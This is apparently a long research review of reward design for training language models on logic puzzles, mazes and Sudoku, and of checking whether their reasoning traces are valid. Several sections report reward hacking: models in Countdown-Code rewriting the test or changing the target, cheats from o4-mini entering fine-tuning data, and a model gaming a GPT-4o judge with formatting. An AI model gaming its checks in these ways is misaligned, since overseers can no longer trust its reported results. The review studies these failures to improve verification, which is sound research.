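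Once every response has the right layout and a complete, readable answer, all responses earn the same format reward, and the total reward is either 3 or −0.5. GRPO computes the same advantages from these values as from 1 and 0, so training reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as it would without a format reward.

Like an answer-only reward, the repaired reward discourages a model from saying that it can't solve a puzzle. If the model uses the right layout but writes "I cannot determine Oliver's type" as its answer, it earns +1 for the layout and −2 for the missing assignment, a total of −1. Any complete guess earns at least −0.5, even when it is wrong.

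### How far "nearly unhackable" holds

Tian Xie et al. call the repaired reward "nearly unhackable", which is a fair description of the answer check. The program compares the model's assignment with the stored solution, so a wrong assignment can't earn the +2 as long as the extraction works. The tag rules also directly address several of the listed exploits.

The paper lists guessing without proper reasoning as a hack, but a lucky guess in the right layout still earns the full 3. The paper describes using regular expressions to check the layout and a comparison to check the answer, but no method for deciding whether the reasoning is genuine. The reward can therefore enforce where the model writes its reasoning but cannot ensure that the reasoning is valid. The trained model occasionally switches into Chinese in the thinking section while keeping its final answer in English, which is consistent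 with a reward that checks only the layout and the answer.

Later work has reused the puzzles and this kind of reward. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) trains models on puzzles with three to seven people and rewards the tags and the final assignment. The paper says this setting tests whether reasoning traces align with "verifiable logical consistency", but neither part of the reward measures this alignment.

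Another language model could judge whether the reasoning is genuine, but the model in training can learn to exploit the judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a case in question answering where this happened by accident. Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO, using GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned a style with headers, bullet points and bold text that the judge accepted. Other models and other mixtures of rewards showed no such jump.

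*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares the two kinds of checker more directly, on mathematics problems. The researchers trained models against several checkers and used GPT-4o to estimate the true accuracy. When the checker was a small language model they had trained for the task, the reward diverged from this estimate after about 450 steps, and training eventually collapsed. The two stayed close with a rule-based checker. This supports Tian Xie et al.'s decision to use simple rules for the final answer, although the comparison concerned answers and not reasoning.

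### The gain in accuracy

The model's accuracy, averaged over puzzles with two to eight islanders, rose from 0.19 to 0.89. The training set had no puzzles with two or eight islanders.

| Islanders | Random guess | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

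Neither random guessing nor a better layout alone can explain these results. The model also improved on competition mathematics, by a relative 125% on the AIME and 38% on the AMC, an easier American contest, which suggests that it learned something more generally useful.

The results don't rule out incomplete elimination. If the model narrowed each eight-islander puzzle it failed to finish to two candidates and then guessed, it would need to derive only 34% of its answers to reach 0.67. The accuracy figures don't show how often it did this, or whether it stopped at the first assignment that fitted.

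An average of 0.89 was unusually high for such a small model in early 2025. In the same comparison, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.81, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.42, and o3-mini at its high setting scored 0.94. A later listing of 26 models, Price Per Token's *knights and knaves*, uses data from the company LayerLens and shows a top score of 99.7% and an average of 52.2%. The strongest models can solve nearly all the puzzles on some versions of this test, but many others still fail often.

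*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models of very different sizes in August 2026. The average score on its 12 text-based logic puzzles was between about 50% and 60%. GPT-5.5 averaged 90% over the four text-based suites, including the puzzles. If the suites count equally, it must have solved at least 60% of the puzzles.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those of *Logic-RL*, whose model was tested on the kind of puzzle and layout it had trained on. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues gave each model one attempt without examples and accepted only an exact match with the expected text. A model that solved a puzzle but added a sentence of explanation would therefore fail. A looser check can avoid this, but it can also reward models that haven't deduced the answer.

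Other logic puzzles are much harder for recent models. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) covers 20 kinds of grid puzzle. Most models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles they were given. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20% of the benchmark's 300 puzzles when asked directly.

### Partial credit in Sudoku and Countdown

Tian Xie et al. gave an answer the same reward, −1.5, whether it got one islander wrong or all of them. Partial credit would let a model raise its reward without solving the puzzle. Many designers still prefer it, because without it a model that never solves a puzzle gets the same reward for every attempt and learns nothing from that puzzle.

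In the arithmetic game Countdown, *Informed Masking* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for reaching the target with the given numbers, 0.1 for using the numbers correctly but missing the target, and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, the 0.1 reward can matter as much as the reward for a full solution, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in a group of eight earns 0.1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is +2.65, the same as for a single correct solution among seven zeros.

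The incentive changes once the model starts to find solutions. If one attempt earns 1, three earn 0.1 and four earn 0, the advantages are about +2.62, −0.20 and −0.51, so training discourages attempts that merely use the right numbers. This partial credit is therefore risky mainly on puzzles the model can't yet solve, and designers introduce it to help with those puzzles.

Sudoku rewards often count correct cells, and including the given digits rewards models for copying them. *DiffThinker* (2025) trains comparison models on 9×9 Sudoku, using as the reward the share of all 81 cells that match the solution, including those already filled in. On a puzzle with 30 given digits, a model that copies them and fills the other 51 cells at random earns about 0.44 on average. *Informed Masking* counts only the cells that were initially empty. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided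 Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) does the same to avoid crediting copied digits. Random filling then earns only 1/9 on average on a 9×9 grid.

Even this version rewards incomplete reasoning. Take a 4×4 Sudoku with two empty cells in each row. A model that uses only the row rule knows which two digits are missing from each row but not their order. If it picks the order at random, it fills half the empty cells correctly on average and receives an average partial reward of 1/2. An outcome reward for the complete grid would average 1/16, because the model would have to guess the order correctly in all four rows.

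*AdaC-GRPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem of this kind in training. When models learning to solve Sudoku puzzles presented as images received credit for partly correct grids, the training reinforced responses that satisfied local constraints but violated global ones. The finding is a useful warning, but the paper mentions it only briefly and gives no rate, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

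They returned to an all-or-nothing reward for the grid, with a separate term for layout, and chose easier puzzles to make up for the lack of successes. Their method trains on groups of puzzles that the model solves between 30% and 80% of the time, moving to harder ones as the model improves. Overall accuracy reached 0.586, compared with 0.427 for ordinary GRPO. On the hardest 9×9 puzzles it reached 0.219, compared with 0.086 for a method that discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. This is good evidence that training on hard puzzles doesn't require partial credit. Unlike a yes-or-no puzzle, a hard Sudoku can't reach the 30% to 80% range through random guessing.

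A format reward can also grow too large. *LogicPuzzleRL* defines a reward that gives each step up to 1 point for format and up to 1 for correct reasoning, plus 1 point for a correct final answer. A response with 20 well-formatted steps could therefore earn up to 20 points without any valid reasoning, far more than the point for the answer. This weakness follows from the formula as written, and no one has documented a model exploiting it.

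Small Sudoku grids have a further weakness, which a perfect checker can't remove. There are only 288 completed 4×4 grids, so a model could memorise them all and look for one that matches the given digits. The million puzzles in the public dataset used in *SPG* (2025) cover all 288 grids, so *SPG* trained on puzzles from 200 of them and tested on puzzles from the other 88.

### When the model can change the checker

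The best-measured exploit in this area comes from a version of Countdown that lets the model edit its own test. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models two program files, one with the numbers, the target and a space for the solution, and another with the test. The model could earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passed. The researchers also checked each solution against the original problem, so they could count hacks exactly.

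They first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the actual game, even though the loophole was available throughout. In its final evaluation, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated in 60.7% of its responses, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

The results were worse when supervised fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini had sometimes tampered with the files when it couldn't find a solution. After fine-tuning on this data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still almost never cheated, but it began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It eventually cheated in 96.3% of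 its responses, nearly always by removing the check. Llama3.1-8B, trained the same way, hardly ever cheated.

A further experiment suggests that the cheating examples caused the change. The researchers kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. All three small models they tested began cheating earlier with 10% or 20% than with 5%.

Ordinary logic-puzzle training doesn't let the model edit the checker, so these rates don't carry over to *Logic-RL*. The loophole also differs from the one in rule-induction tasks, where models pass a checker by listing the labels of individual examples. But the way the cheats entered the training data is relevant to any puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues kept only the solutions that passed the test, as is common, and the cheats passed. Keeping every knights and knaves response with the right assignment would also keep the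 lucky guesses, and supervised fine-tuning would then teach the model to imitate them.

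## Checking each deduction by hand and with a solver

Unlike a program that checks only the layout and the final answer, a solver can tell a valid inference from an invalid one, because logic puzzles translate directly into formal constraints. The check relies on the fact that if a statement follows from the clues, the clues and the statement's negation cannot all be true.

### The basic check

For the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, the check works like this:

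1. Translate the clues into constraints. Let $Z$ mean "Zoey is a knight" and $O$ mean "Oliver is a knight". With $\neg$ for "not", Zoey's remark gives $Z \Leftrightarrow \neg O$ and Oliver's gives $O \Leftrightarrow (O \Leftrightarrow \neg Z)$.
2. Translate the step. "Zoey is a knave" becomes $\neg Z$.
3. Add the step's negation, $Z$, to the clues and run the solver. If Zoey is a knight, Oliver is a knave and both halves of Oliver's statement are false. That makes the statement as a whole true, which is impossible for a knave. No assignment works, so the clues entail the step.
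4. Add the step itself to the clues and run the solver again. This time an assignment works, with Zoey a knave and Oliver a knight.

The last query checks for translation errors that make the clues contradict each other. Contradictory constraints entail every statement, so with such an error, any deduction would pass the query in step 3.

A solver can return results other than yes or no. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) lists two from Z3, a widely used solver. Z3 returns "unknown" when its method is incomplete or it runs out of time, and an error message when it can't interpret the input. Neither result shows that a step is wrong, so a careful evaluator counts them separately from steps shown to be wrong.

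### Valid, novel and contradictory steps

Ali and colleagues built their training method, SPRING, on finer definitions. They separate the rules of a puzzle type, such as "each house has exactly one owner", from the clues of a particular puzzle. In the table below, $R$ stands for the rules, $K$ the clues, $E$ the earlier steps that caused no contradiction, and $s$ the new step.

The examples use a three-house puzzle from the paper. Its clues are that Alice lives directly to the left of the cat owner, Bob drinks tea, the tea drinker lives in house 2, Carol owns the fish, and the dog owner drinks coffee. The solution puts Alice in house 1 with the dog and coffee, Bob in house 2 with the cat and tea, and Carol in house 3 with the fish and juice.

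| Property | Solver test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | $R$, $K$ and $s$ can all hold, but $R$, $K$ and $\neg s$ cannot | "Alice does not live in house 3" |
| Tautological | $R$ and $\neg s$ cannot both hold | "Alice and Bob live in different houses" |
| Novel | $s$ is valid, not tautological and not a restated clue, and $R$, $E$ and $\neg s$ can all hold | "Bob owns the cat", if the earlier steps only place people in houses |
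| Contradictory | $R$, $K$, $E$ and $s$ cannot all hold | "Bob drinks coffee" |
| Consistent with the final answer | $R$, all the steps and the final answer can hold together | Steps that put Bob in house 2, followed by an answer that does the same |

The test for novelty leaves out the clues because they already entail every valid step, so nothing would count as novel if they were included. A step that isn't novel is not necessarily padding, because the derivation may still need it. For example, if the model has shown that Bob lives in house 2 and that Alice does not live in house 3, the rules leave only house 1 for Alice, so the necessary step "Alice lives in house 1" is valid but not novel.

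The definition of validity has a more serious weakness. When a puzzle has exactly one solution, the clues entail every definite claim that is true in that solution and contradict every one that is false, so the definition counts any true claim as valid. Ali and colleagues' data fit this. In the four grid puzzles they examined most closely, every formal statement the solver could parse was either valid or contradictory. One failed trace had 40 such statements, 22 valid and 18 contradictory.

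On puzzles like these, testing a claim against all the clues gives the same result as looking it up in the answer key, so a correct guess in the middle of a trace counts as a valid step. The test is more informative when several assignments fit the rules, as in many AR-LSAT questions. If the only rule is that talk A comes before talk B, the claim "A comes before C" neither follows from the rule nor contradicts it, and a solver can identify it as unsupported.

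### William and Chloe

Two traces from *Logic-RL* illustrate this weakness. Tian Xie et al. present them as examples of behaviour that emerged during training. They abridge both, so the full responses may contain reasoning missing from the printed versions.

In the puzzle about William and Chloe, five islanders speak. William says he and Chloe are both knights. Chloe says Lily is a knight. Lily says William is a knave and Jack is a knight. Jack says William is a knave. Logan says Lily is a knave if and only if William is a knave.

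The model starts by assuming that William is a knight. It writes that both parts of William's statement must then be true, but adds that the part about Chloe "cannot determine the truth about Chloe at this point". It then writes that "therefore" William cannot be a knight, because that would lead to a contradiction, but it hasn't derived one. Not knowing Chloe's type would be no reason to reject the assumption. Chloe's type also follows from the assumption, because if William is a knight, William's claim that Chloe is a knight must be true.

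The conclusion is still true, and a valid argument for it takes only one more line. If William is a knight, William's statement makes Chloe a knight, and Chloe's statement makes Lily a knight. Lily then truthfully calls William a knave, which contradicts the assumption.

Next, the model generates a plan to test both possibilities. It assumes that Chloe is a knight, infers that Lily is one too, repeats Lily's statement, and then lists Chloe as a knight among the facts it has determined. The printed text never considers the case where Chloe is a knave. The paper labels these passages "hesitate", "explore" and "summarize". The labels describe the wording well enough, but testing only one of the two cases doesn't establish that Chloe is a knight.

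The missing case is easy to complete. William is a knave, so Jack's statement is true and Jack is a knight. That makes both parts of Lily's statement true, so Lily is a knight. Chloe's claim that Lily is a knight is therefore true, so Chloe is a knight. Logan's statement links a false claim about Lily to a true one about William, so it is false and Logan is a knave. The knights are Chloe, Lily and Jack, and the knaves are William and Logan.

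### Jacob and Benjamin

The other trace comes from a puzzle with six islanders. Tian Xie et al. print it to show the model switching languages, and the faulty passage is in Chinese. The table compares each islander's claim with the assignment the model reaches at the end of the passage.

| Islander | Claim | Model's conclusion | Claim under that conclusion | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin | If Sophia is a knight, so is Evelyn | Knave | True | No |
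| Michael | Benjamin is a knave or James is a knight | Knave | True | No |
| Evelyn | Sophia is a knight or James is a knave | Knight | True | Yes |
| Sophia | If Michael is a knave, James is a knight | Knight | False | No |
| James | Sophia or Evelyn is a knight | Knave | True | No |
| Jacob | Benjamin is a knave and Sophia is a knight | Knight | True | Yes |

The model assumes that Jacob is a knight and correctly infers that Benjamin is a knave and Sophia is a knight. It then treats Benjamin's if-then statement as true and concludes that Evelyn is a knight because Sophia is. But the model has already inferred that Benjamin is a knave, so his statement must be false. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so Evelyn would have to be a knave. In another trace in the same paper, about Jack, Samuel and Lily, the model states this rule and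 applies it correctly.

If the model had used the rule here, it would have refuted its supposition almost immediately. If Evelyn were a knave and Sophia a knight, Evelyn's claim that Sophia is a knight or James is a knave would be true, but a knave can't make a true claim. Jacob is therefore a knave.

The same argument shows that Benjamin is a knight, because a false statement from him would again make Sophia a knight and Evelyn a knave. Michael's claim then reduces to "James is a knight", so Michael and James are the same type. Sophia's claim is true exactly when James is a knight, so she is the same type too. Evelyn's claim is true whichever type that is, so Evelyn is a knight. This makes James's claim true, so James, Michael and Sophia are also knights, and Jacob is the only knave.

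If the model submitted its six-person conclusion, the outcome reward would have penalised it. The faulty argument about William would have cost nothing.

### Testing a step against its stated reasons

Testing the steps in these traces against all the clues gives misleading results. "William is not a knight" passes because it is true in the solution. "Evelyn is a knight" also passes, even though the reasoning about Jacob goes wrong at that line. The model correctly inferred "Benjamin is a knave" from its supposition, but this step fails if the translation drops the supposition and turns it into a plain claim.

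Keeping the supposition doesn't solve the problem. The clues entail "if Jacob is a knight, then Evelyn is a knight", but only because Jacob is a knave and an if-then statement with a false first part is automatically true. For the same reason, they also entail "if Jacob is a knight, then Evelyn is a knave". To test novelty, Ali and colleagues define a "strong implication" that excludes such automatic truths by requiring the first part to be compatible with the background theory. As a general test of validity, it would also reject good arguments, since every proof by contradiction starts from a supposition that the clues rule out.

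A better approach is to test each step against only the reasons the model gives for it. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) have the model write each step as a record containing an identifier, the logical rule, the conclusion in formal language, and a list of fewer than five clues or earlier steps on which the conclusion depends. A prover then tests whether the listed items entail the conclusion.

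For the faulty step in the Jacob puzzle, the listed items would be Benjamin's clue, "Benjamin is a knave" and "Sophia is a knight". All three can hold while Evelyn is a knave, so the step fails. The two kinds of test give opposite verdicts on all four of the steps below:

| Step | Against all the clues | Against the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "William is not a knight" | Passes | Fails |
| "Chloe is a knight", after testing one case | Passes | Fails |
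| "Benjamin is a knave", under the supposition about Jacob | Fails if read as a plain claim | Passes |
| "Evelyn is a knight", under the same supposition | Passes | Fails |

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this local test with a global one, which checks whether the final conclusion follows from the premises the proof uses. The global test catches proofs in which each step looks valid but one rests on an invented fact. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that models often make up an intermediate claim when they can't find a legitimate path to the target conclusion.

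The local test can be too strict, because a step also fails if the model had a good reason but didn't list it. People often leave out obvious premises too. Adding Chloe's and Lily's statements to the reasons for "William is not a knight" would make the inference valid. A failure shows that the written argument is incomplete, but the network may still have worked out the conclusion properly.

### What a solver can miss

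A solver works from the translation it receives, and in SPRING the model being trained translates the clues itself. Even the translation instructions can be wrong. For the clue "There is one house between Eric and the bird keeper", Ali and colleagues' prompt tells the model to write that Eric's house number plus 2 equals the bird keeper's. The clue allows either order, but this constraint always puts Eric on the left. If the bird keeper lives to Eric's left in the correct solution, the solver will reject true steps.

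Ali and colleagues' check for a unique solution catches some mistakes, but a mistranslated puzzle can also have exactly one solution, which may be wrong. Comparing the solver's solution with the stored answer is a stronger safeguard. For generated puzzles such as knights and knaves, the generator already has the clues in formal form, so the checker only needs to translate the steps.

The solver also doesn't check steps that remain in prose. SPRING asks for alternating lines of explanation and formal statement, and the solver tests only the formal ones. In one solved grid puzzle, the solver could read 11 of the trace's 22 steps. A model can write a bad explanation next to a true formal statement and pass. Chen and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own method, because the formal statements it extracts may not cover all of the written reasoning.

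A high rate of valid steps can also leave out statements that the solver couldn't parse. One variant of Ali and colleagues' model had a validity rate of 95% in its solved traces, but the rate covered only the 69% of formal statements that the solver could parse, so the solver confirmed about 66% of all formal statements in those traces.

Even when a model is asked for a complete formal proof, the proof may not match its written argument. Chen and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On a set of hard logic problems, only 13.8% of responses had both a right answer and a fully verified proof, and on a still harder set only about 4% did. The proofs that passed typically consisted of one generic command to simplify the problem, and had little to do with the written argument.

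A check can also fail for a trivial reason. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives two examples from school mathematics that its checker marks as invalid. In one, the model uses a symbol it never defined. In the other, it adds 7 to the wrong quantity but still gets the right answer, because the right quantity and the wrong one are both 0. The undefined symbol may just be sloppy notation, but using the wrong quantity is a mistake in the reasoning. Reports of how often traces are invalid should count the two separately.

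A model can take only valid steps and still get no closer to a solution, for example by restating clues, repeating earlier conclusions or noting that Alice and Bob live in different houses. Ali and colleagues therefore reward novel steps, which improved accuracy in their experiments. Consistency is even weaker evidence of a solution. Of the 184 grid puzzles that one SPRING model got wrong, the solver classed the output as consistent in 84.

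As the Jacob puzzle shows, the checker has to track where a supposition begins, which later steps depend on it, and where it ends. Otherwise every sound proof by contradiction will look like a series of false claims. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses a language model to convert traces into a form that records some of this, giving each step a type and a list of premises. But its "assume" type is for establishing facts from the context, so a checker for knights and knaves would also need a type for suppositions made only to be refuted.

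### Solvers and language-model judges

A language model can judge a trace without translating it, so it is convenient for free prose, including the traces from SATBench. However, it may accept a fluent but invalid argument. Wu and colleagues measured how often each method agreed with human experts on logical proofs. In the hybrid method, a language model translates each step and Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, tests it.

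| Method | Agreement on single steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, thinking version | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as translator, with Prover9 | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was tested as both judge and translator, and its agreement on single steps was more than 21 points higher when it only had to translate. The judges did worse even though they had reference proofs. This is good evidence for leaving the logical verdict to a prover. However, the setting made translation easier, because Wu and colleagues built their problems from seven basic argument forms and gave the translator examples that matched the benchmark's sentences with their formal versions. The rambling traces of a model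 trained with an outcome reward would probably be harder to translate.

The two methods also tend to make opposite mistakes. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict symbolic checker with a small language-model judge on 400 answers to mathematics problems. They disagreed on 59, and each time the judge accepted an answer that the checker rejected. The checker accepted no wrong answers in this sample but rejected some right ones. The comparison covered only final answers, but if the same pattern holds for steps, a strict checker will understate the share of valid traces and a judge will overstate it, so using both gives a rough range for the true share.

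Judges improve when they have a narrower task. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single general judge agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. Its replacement, a set of one judge for the final answer and four for particular kinds of faulty step, reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. For logic puzzles, one judge could, for example, look only for unclosed cases while a solver tests the individual inferences.

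### SymStep and its 14 puzzles

A checker can also work while the model is still solving the puzzle. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model makes one claim at a time about a grid puzzle, such as that Bob's house is blue or that Alice's pet is not the dog. A program keeps a table of the values still possible for each person. If a claim conflicts with the table, the program rejects it and explains the conflict. Otherwise, it accepts the claim, crosses out the values the claim rules out and fills in any cell that has only one value left. A second version, SymStep+G, also gives hints by naming an unsolved cell with the fewest remaining values.

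This program tests whether a claim is consistent with the claims it has already accepted. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the clues entail the claim. In their first puzzle, Carol owns the fish. As they describe the program, the table starts with every value open, so a first claim that Carol owns the cat would pass. The model would receive the message "Correct deduction accepted", and the false claim would then exclude true ones.

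The method was tested with Claude Haiku on LGP-14, a set of 14 handmade puzzles with three to five people and two or three attributes each.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2 of 14 |
| Step-by-step reasoning in prose | 0 of 14 |
| Answer, then self-correction | 5 of 14 |
| Logic-LM, which has the model write a complete solver program | 0 of 14 |
| SymStep | 12 of 14 |
| SymStep+G | 14 of 14 |

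The scores of zero are doubtful. Some of these puzzles are very small, and the paper reports that its program for reading answers failed on the wordier output of a larger model, Claude Sonnet. Haiku also scored 0 out of 35 on the smaller grid puzzles from *ZebraLogic*, both with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. Before any training, Ali and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, solved 11% of a test set that included much larger puzzles. The program may have missed some of Haiku's right answers. SymStep avoids this problem because it takes the answer from its own table.

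The paper prints one failure, in which Haiku correctly deduces in prose that Adam is an engineer and Chris is a teacher, then swaps their jobs in its final answer. Every deduction is valid, but the trace fails Ali and colleagues' test of whether the reasoning matches the final answer.

A further experiment tested the two parts of SymStep+G separately on six of the puzzles, with three runs each. The model solved all 18 attempts with hints alone, and 72% when contradictions were rejected but no hints were given. It rarely contradicted itself in either condition, and its failures without hints came from repeating itself. Catching bad steps therefore accounts for little of the improvement. The program also fills in about 60% of the assignments itself. The experiment can't show how much the format and the bookkeeping contributed, because it had no condition in which the model made single claims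 with neither hints nor error messages.

Some of the hints also do the model's reasoning for it. In the printed solution to the first puzzle, once red is the only colour left, the program outputs a hint that Alice's house must be red. After the model repeats this, the program outputs another hint that Alice's pet must be the cat, although the model has not yet made any claim about pets. That doesn't follow from the colours alone, so the program must have used the clue that the person in the red house has a cat. The model repeats the hint about the cat as its next "deduction", and the program accepts it.

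## Measuring how often right answers follow invalid traces

A program or judge that can assess single steps can also assess a whole trace, which is valid if every step passes and invalid otherwise. Combining this verdict with the check on the answer gives four possible outcomes, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues distinguish in *VeriLogic* (2026).

| | Valid trace | Invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A derivation, or sound steps followed by a lucky guess | A guess, a recalled answer, hidden computation, or a mistake that did no harm |
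| Wrong answer | Sound steps with a slip or a bad guess at the end | A failed attempt |

Accuracy is the sum of the two cells in the top row, so a model could score 60% whether all or none of its right answers followed valid traces. Sound reasoning with a slip at the end also counts as a failure.

Even the top-left cell gives only an upper limit on how often a model deduces its answers, because a model could write a valid proof that played no part in its choice of answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes validity (whether a trace is sound reasoning) from faithfulness (whether the trace reflects what the model relied on).

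### Mazes with a checkable search

The most detailed measurements of these outcomes come from mazes. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30×30 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of a search through it, and the resulting path.

The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of open cells, which it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each cell $n$ a score:

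$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start, and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* takes the open cell with the lowest score, closes it, adds its free neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it closes the goal. The trace has one entry for each cell it opens or closes.

A checker replays the model's trace entry by entry. It rejects the trace if any entry is unreadable, refers to a wall, opens a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal or whose final path differs from the one the search implies. Neither the trace nor the path has to be optimal.

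The models used a version of the Qwen2.5 architecture with about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. One model trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, in which only one route connects any two cells. Another trained on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls, in which several routes can connect two cells.

On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the loop-free model found a right path 79.9% of the time, and about 2% of those paths followed an invalid trace. The random-wall model found a right path 56.2% of the time, and 19% of those paths followed an invalid trace, although the model had trained only on valid ones.

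Right answers were also less likely to have valid traces on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 loop-free mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes). On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of right answers had valid traces. On mazes with A* traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, accuracy fell to 16.2%, and only 51.8% of the right answers had valid traces. A validity rate measured on easy puzzles may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on hard ones.

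### Validity before and after GRPO

The researchers then trained both main models further with GRPO, on 10,000 new mazes each. They report accuracy and the share of right answers with valid traces. Multiplying the two gives the share of all test mazes in each cell of the top row:

| Model, tested on its own kind of maze | Stage of GRPO | Right path, valid trace | Right path, invalid trace | Wrong path |
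|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Start | 77.6% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Loop-free | Checkpoint 70 | 87.0% | 1.9% | 11.1% |
| Loop-free | Checkpoint 140 | 88.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Random-wall | Start | 45.6% | 10.6% | 43.8% |
| Random-wall | Checkpoint 70 | 53.8% | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| Random-wall | Checkpoint 140 | 38.7% | 50.4% | 10.9% |

The random-wall model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1% during GRPO, but the model produced fewer right answers with valid traces than before, and more than half of its right answers followed invalid traces. Right answers with valid traces also became rarer on the other four kinds of maze in the test. Depending on the kind of maze, 81% to 93% of right answers had valid traces before GRPO, and 43% to 52% did afterwards.

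In the loop-free model, validity rose slightly. On a related kind of maze with longer corridors, the share of right answers with valid traces rose from 87.4% to 92.9%. The paper's abstract reports that GRPO did not improve validity, which is too strong a summary of these numbers.

The two models are a useful test of the theorem by Wen and colleagues, which predicts that GRPO makes valid traces more common. They also expected the success rate of flawed traces, $\beta$, to fall during training as coincidental successes became rarer, but in the random-wall model it rose. Among all responses outside the "right path, valid trace" column, the share with a right path was 20% at the start, 62% at checkpoint 70 and 82% at checkpoint 140. Valid traces in that model became more common at first and then less common. In the loop-free model, the same share stayed between 10% and 14%, and valid traces kept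 increasing.

A likely explanation is that the theorem assumes one fixed success rate for all flawed traces, while GRPO can reinforce the kinds of flawed traces that reach right answers. Random-wall mazes may allow more of these, because several paths can be right. But this explanation was devised after the results from two models were known, and the paper reports only one GRPO run for each.

Traces can also be invalid for very different reasons. Across the five kinds of maze, the first error in 18% to 40% of the random-wall model's traces was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list. The model might have jumped to a cell its search had never reached, or it might have left out the entry that opened the cell. The first resembles an unsupported deduction and the second an unstated premise, but the checker counts both as the same error. One such error makes the whole trace invalid, even if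 it is thousands of tokens long.

### Traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* also tested whether the content of the training traces mattered. The researchers shuffled the traces between mazes, so that each maze kept its own correct path but had another maze's search trace. The table shows the accuracy of models trained this way, before any GRPO.

| Training data | Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
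|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Loop-free | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Loop-free | Open caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random-wall | Random-wall | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random-wall | Open caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

None of the swapped-trace models' right answers had a valid trace. Their traces typically started exploring from the wrong cell, as a search of a different maze would. A model trained on loop-free mazes and their solution paths, without traces, reached only 10.0% accuracy, so the irrelevant traces somehow helped. After GRPO, the model trained on loop-free mazes with swapped traces solved 99.5% of its mazes, still without producing a valid trace.

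Luck can't explain the right answers that follow invalid traces, because a random sequence of moves almost never reaches the goal. The network must have computed the path in a way that its trace doesn't show. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra tokens act like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not a person can interpret them.

Counting valid traces as a share of right answers can make reasoning appear to decline even when the model produces right answers with valid traces on more mazes. When a model was trained with half of its traces swapped, GRPO raised its accuracy from 61.8% to 87.9%, while the share of right answers with valid traces fell from 81.2% to 73.6%. As a share of all mazes, however, right answers with valid traces rose from 50% to 65%, and right answers with invalid traces rose from 12% to 23%. With three quarters of the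 traces swapped, valid traces became less common by both measures.

A test on a larger model weakens the claim that the content of traces is unimportant. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces written in English. On mazes with longer corridors, it scored 78.2% after training on paths alone, 76.6% with irrelevant, swapped traces and 99.3% with correct traces. When it was trained on correct traces, all its right answers had valid traces. The paper calls these results largely consistent with those of the small models, but swapped traces gave this model no advantage over having no traces, while correct traces raised its score by about 21 percentage points.

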